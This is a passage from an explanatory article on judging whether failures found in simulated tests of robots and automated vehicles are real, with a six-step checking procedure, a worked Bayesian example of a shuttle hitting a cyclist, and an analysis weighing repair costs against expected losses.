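| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Different table layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Lighting, blur and contrast | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A new failure caused by a changed table layout deserves more weight if it appears in REALM than in VLA-Arena, which exaggerates that weakness. VLA-Arena understates weakness with unfamiliar objects, so passing its tests with them provides little reassurance.

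These scores apply to broad kinds of change and don't measure how often a single failure recurs. A developer could build a better record by logging every simulated failure it tries on hardware, with its cause and the result. Twenty or thirty entries for each kind of failure would be enough for a rough starting estimate.

### Six steps from a simulated failure to a decision

The checks below start with the cheapest. Engineers can stop as soon as further results wouldn't change what they do.

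1. **Repeat the run.** Twenty identical runs show whether the failure happens nearly every time or only occasionally. Fremont and colleagues expect tests with steady results to be easier to reproduce on a track. But widely varying results may mean that the driving software overreacts to tiny differences, which is a fault in itself. A failure in one run out of 20 is therefore no reason to close the case.
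2. **Vary settings that shouldn't matter.** These include the colour of a distant building, the image resolution and the length of the physics steps. A failure that disappears with a different background isn't necessarily an artifact, because a neural network that is confused by scenery in simulation may be confused by real scenery too.
3. **Find the cause.** The diagnostic checks described for simulator exploits belong here. A fault in planning logic deserves more weight than a failure that depends on simulated friction or lidar reflections, at least until someone has measured the real values.
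4. **Try another simulator.** Engineers should first check that it can represent the suspected cause. A simulator that gives the software the true positions of all obstacles can't confirm or rule out a detection failure.
5. **Test on hardware.** The team should decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a recurrence, and should include cases with slightly different timings or positions.
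6. **Watch for it in use.** Collisions are too rare to wait for, so engineers should log the events that would lead to one, such as a cyclist disappearing from the car's list of nearby objects.

Engineers should call a simulated failure an artifact only when they have found the error in the simulator and correcting it makes the failure disappear. If they have only failed to reproduce it on hardware, it remains unresolved, as did the farm robot's apparent failure to notice the end of a row.

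### A cyclist beside a shuttle

In an invented example, a search through 5,000 simulated tests finds one in which an automated shuttle turns right and hits a cyclist riding alongside on the right. In the company's earlier hardware tests, 40% of similar failures from searches of this length recurred. Long searches tend to pick out simulator errors, but the 40% already reflects this, so it is a fair starting point for estimating the chance that this failure would recur on hardware.

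The team updates this figure after each check with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{artifact} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artifact})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{artifact})}$$

The team multiplies the odds that the danger is real by how many times more likely the new result is if the danger is real than if it is an artifact. A 40% chance is equivalent to odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67.

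| Check | Result | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Company's record | 40% of similar failures recurred | 40% |
| 20 identical runs | Collision in 17 | 40% |
| 40 runs with irrelevant changes | Collision in 34 | 57% |
| Search for the cause | Software loses track of a partly hidden cyclist | 80% |
| Another simulator | No collision, but it supplies true positions | 80% |
| 10 track runs with a dummy | No collision | 10% |

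The 17 collisions show that the failure is easy to repeat, but an artifact could be just as repeatable, so the odds that the danger is real stay the same. The team estimates that real dangers persist through the irrelevant changes twice as often as artifacts do, which doubles the odds to 1.33.

The team then finds in the log that a parked van briefly hid the cyclist. When the cyclist reappeared, the tracking software treated them as a new, stationary object, and the shuttle turned. The real shuttle runs the same tracking code, so the team considers this finding three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and the odds of a real danger rise to 4 to 1.

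The second simulator tells the software where every cyclist is, so the software can't lose track of one, and a pass is no evidence either way. Without step 4's check, the pass would have misleadingly lowered the estimated chance that the danger is real from 80% to 47%, assuming the simulator reproduced 80% of real dangers and 10% of artifacts, as in the earlier example.

The effect of the track runs depends on how often a real fault would cause a collision on the track. The team assumes it would do so in 30% of runs. If the fault were real, ten runs without a collision would then happen only 2.8% of the time, so the chance that it is real drops to 10%. Three runs without a collision would have left that chance at 58%. If a real fault caused a collision in only 5% of runs, ten runs without one would be quite likely, and the chance that the fault is real would still be 71%.

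A single collision with the dummy would have shown that the danger exists outside the simulator. Runs without a collision are weaker evidence, and engineers need to state the failure rate they want to rule out before drawing conclusions from them.

All these ratios are estimates, and multiplying them assumes that each check adds new information. If two checks respond to the same simulator error, the same evidence is counted twice. Writing the assumptions down matters more than the exact percentages, because colleagues can then dispute the 30% instead of arguing about whether the failure "looks real".

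### The cost of each mistake

A team can dismiss a real danger or spend money fixing one that doesn't exist. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real, $L$ the expected loss if it is real and nobody fixes it, and $C$ the full cost of the fix. If the fix works, it is worth making when

$$p\,L > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose repairing the shuttle's tracking software costs $60,000, and the expected loss from injured cyclists over the fleet's lifetime would be $3 million if the simulated failure also occurs in the field. The repair is worth making if the chance of that is above 2%, so the team should make it even if the chance is only 10%. If the failure only scraped the shuttle against a kerb, with an expected loss of $75,000, the threshold would be 80%, and a 10% chance would justify waiting.

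A fixed rule such as "ignore failures that don't recur on the track" is therefore dangerous, because it applies equally to a scraped kerb and an injured cyclist. The person who gets hurt usually doesn't pay for the repair, so a company that counts only its own costs will set $L$ too low.

Fixing a false danger can also cause harm. Suppose the repaired software keeps hidden cyclists in memory for longer and sometimes brakes for someone who has already left. Cars behind the shuttle may then hit it. If the expected loss from those collisions is $400,000, the full cost of the repair is $460,000, and the threshold rises to about 15%.

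The decision about this repair now depends on the uncertain assumption about the track runs. The team should make the repair if the chance that the fault is real is 71%, but not if it is 10%. More track runs could settle the question. If a real fault caused a collision in 5% of runs, it would take about 60 runs without a collision to bring that chance down to 15%. At the GoMentum pace, that is a little over a day of driving, a small effort compared with making an unnecessary repair or leaving a real fault in place.

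Meanwhile, the team could make the shuttle turn right more slowly, or look for a repair that causes less unnecessary braking. A temporary limit needs much less evidence than a permanent change, because the team can remove it if the danger turns out to be an artifact of the simulation.

A search may also produce more failures than a team can investigate. The team can then rank them by $p\,L/C$, the expected loss avoided per dollar spent. A probable kerb scrape may rank below a collision that has only a 5% chance of being real. Failures near the bottom belong, with their estimated probabilities, in the dated record of unfixed dangers suggested earlier.
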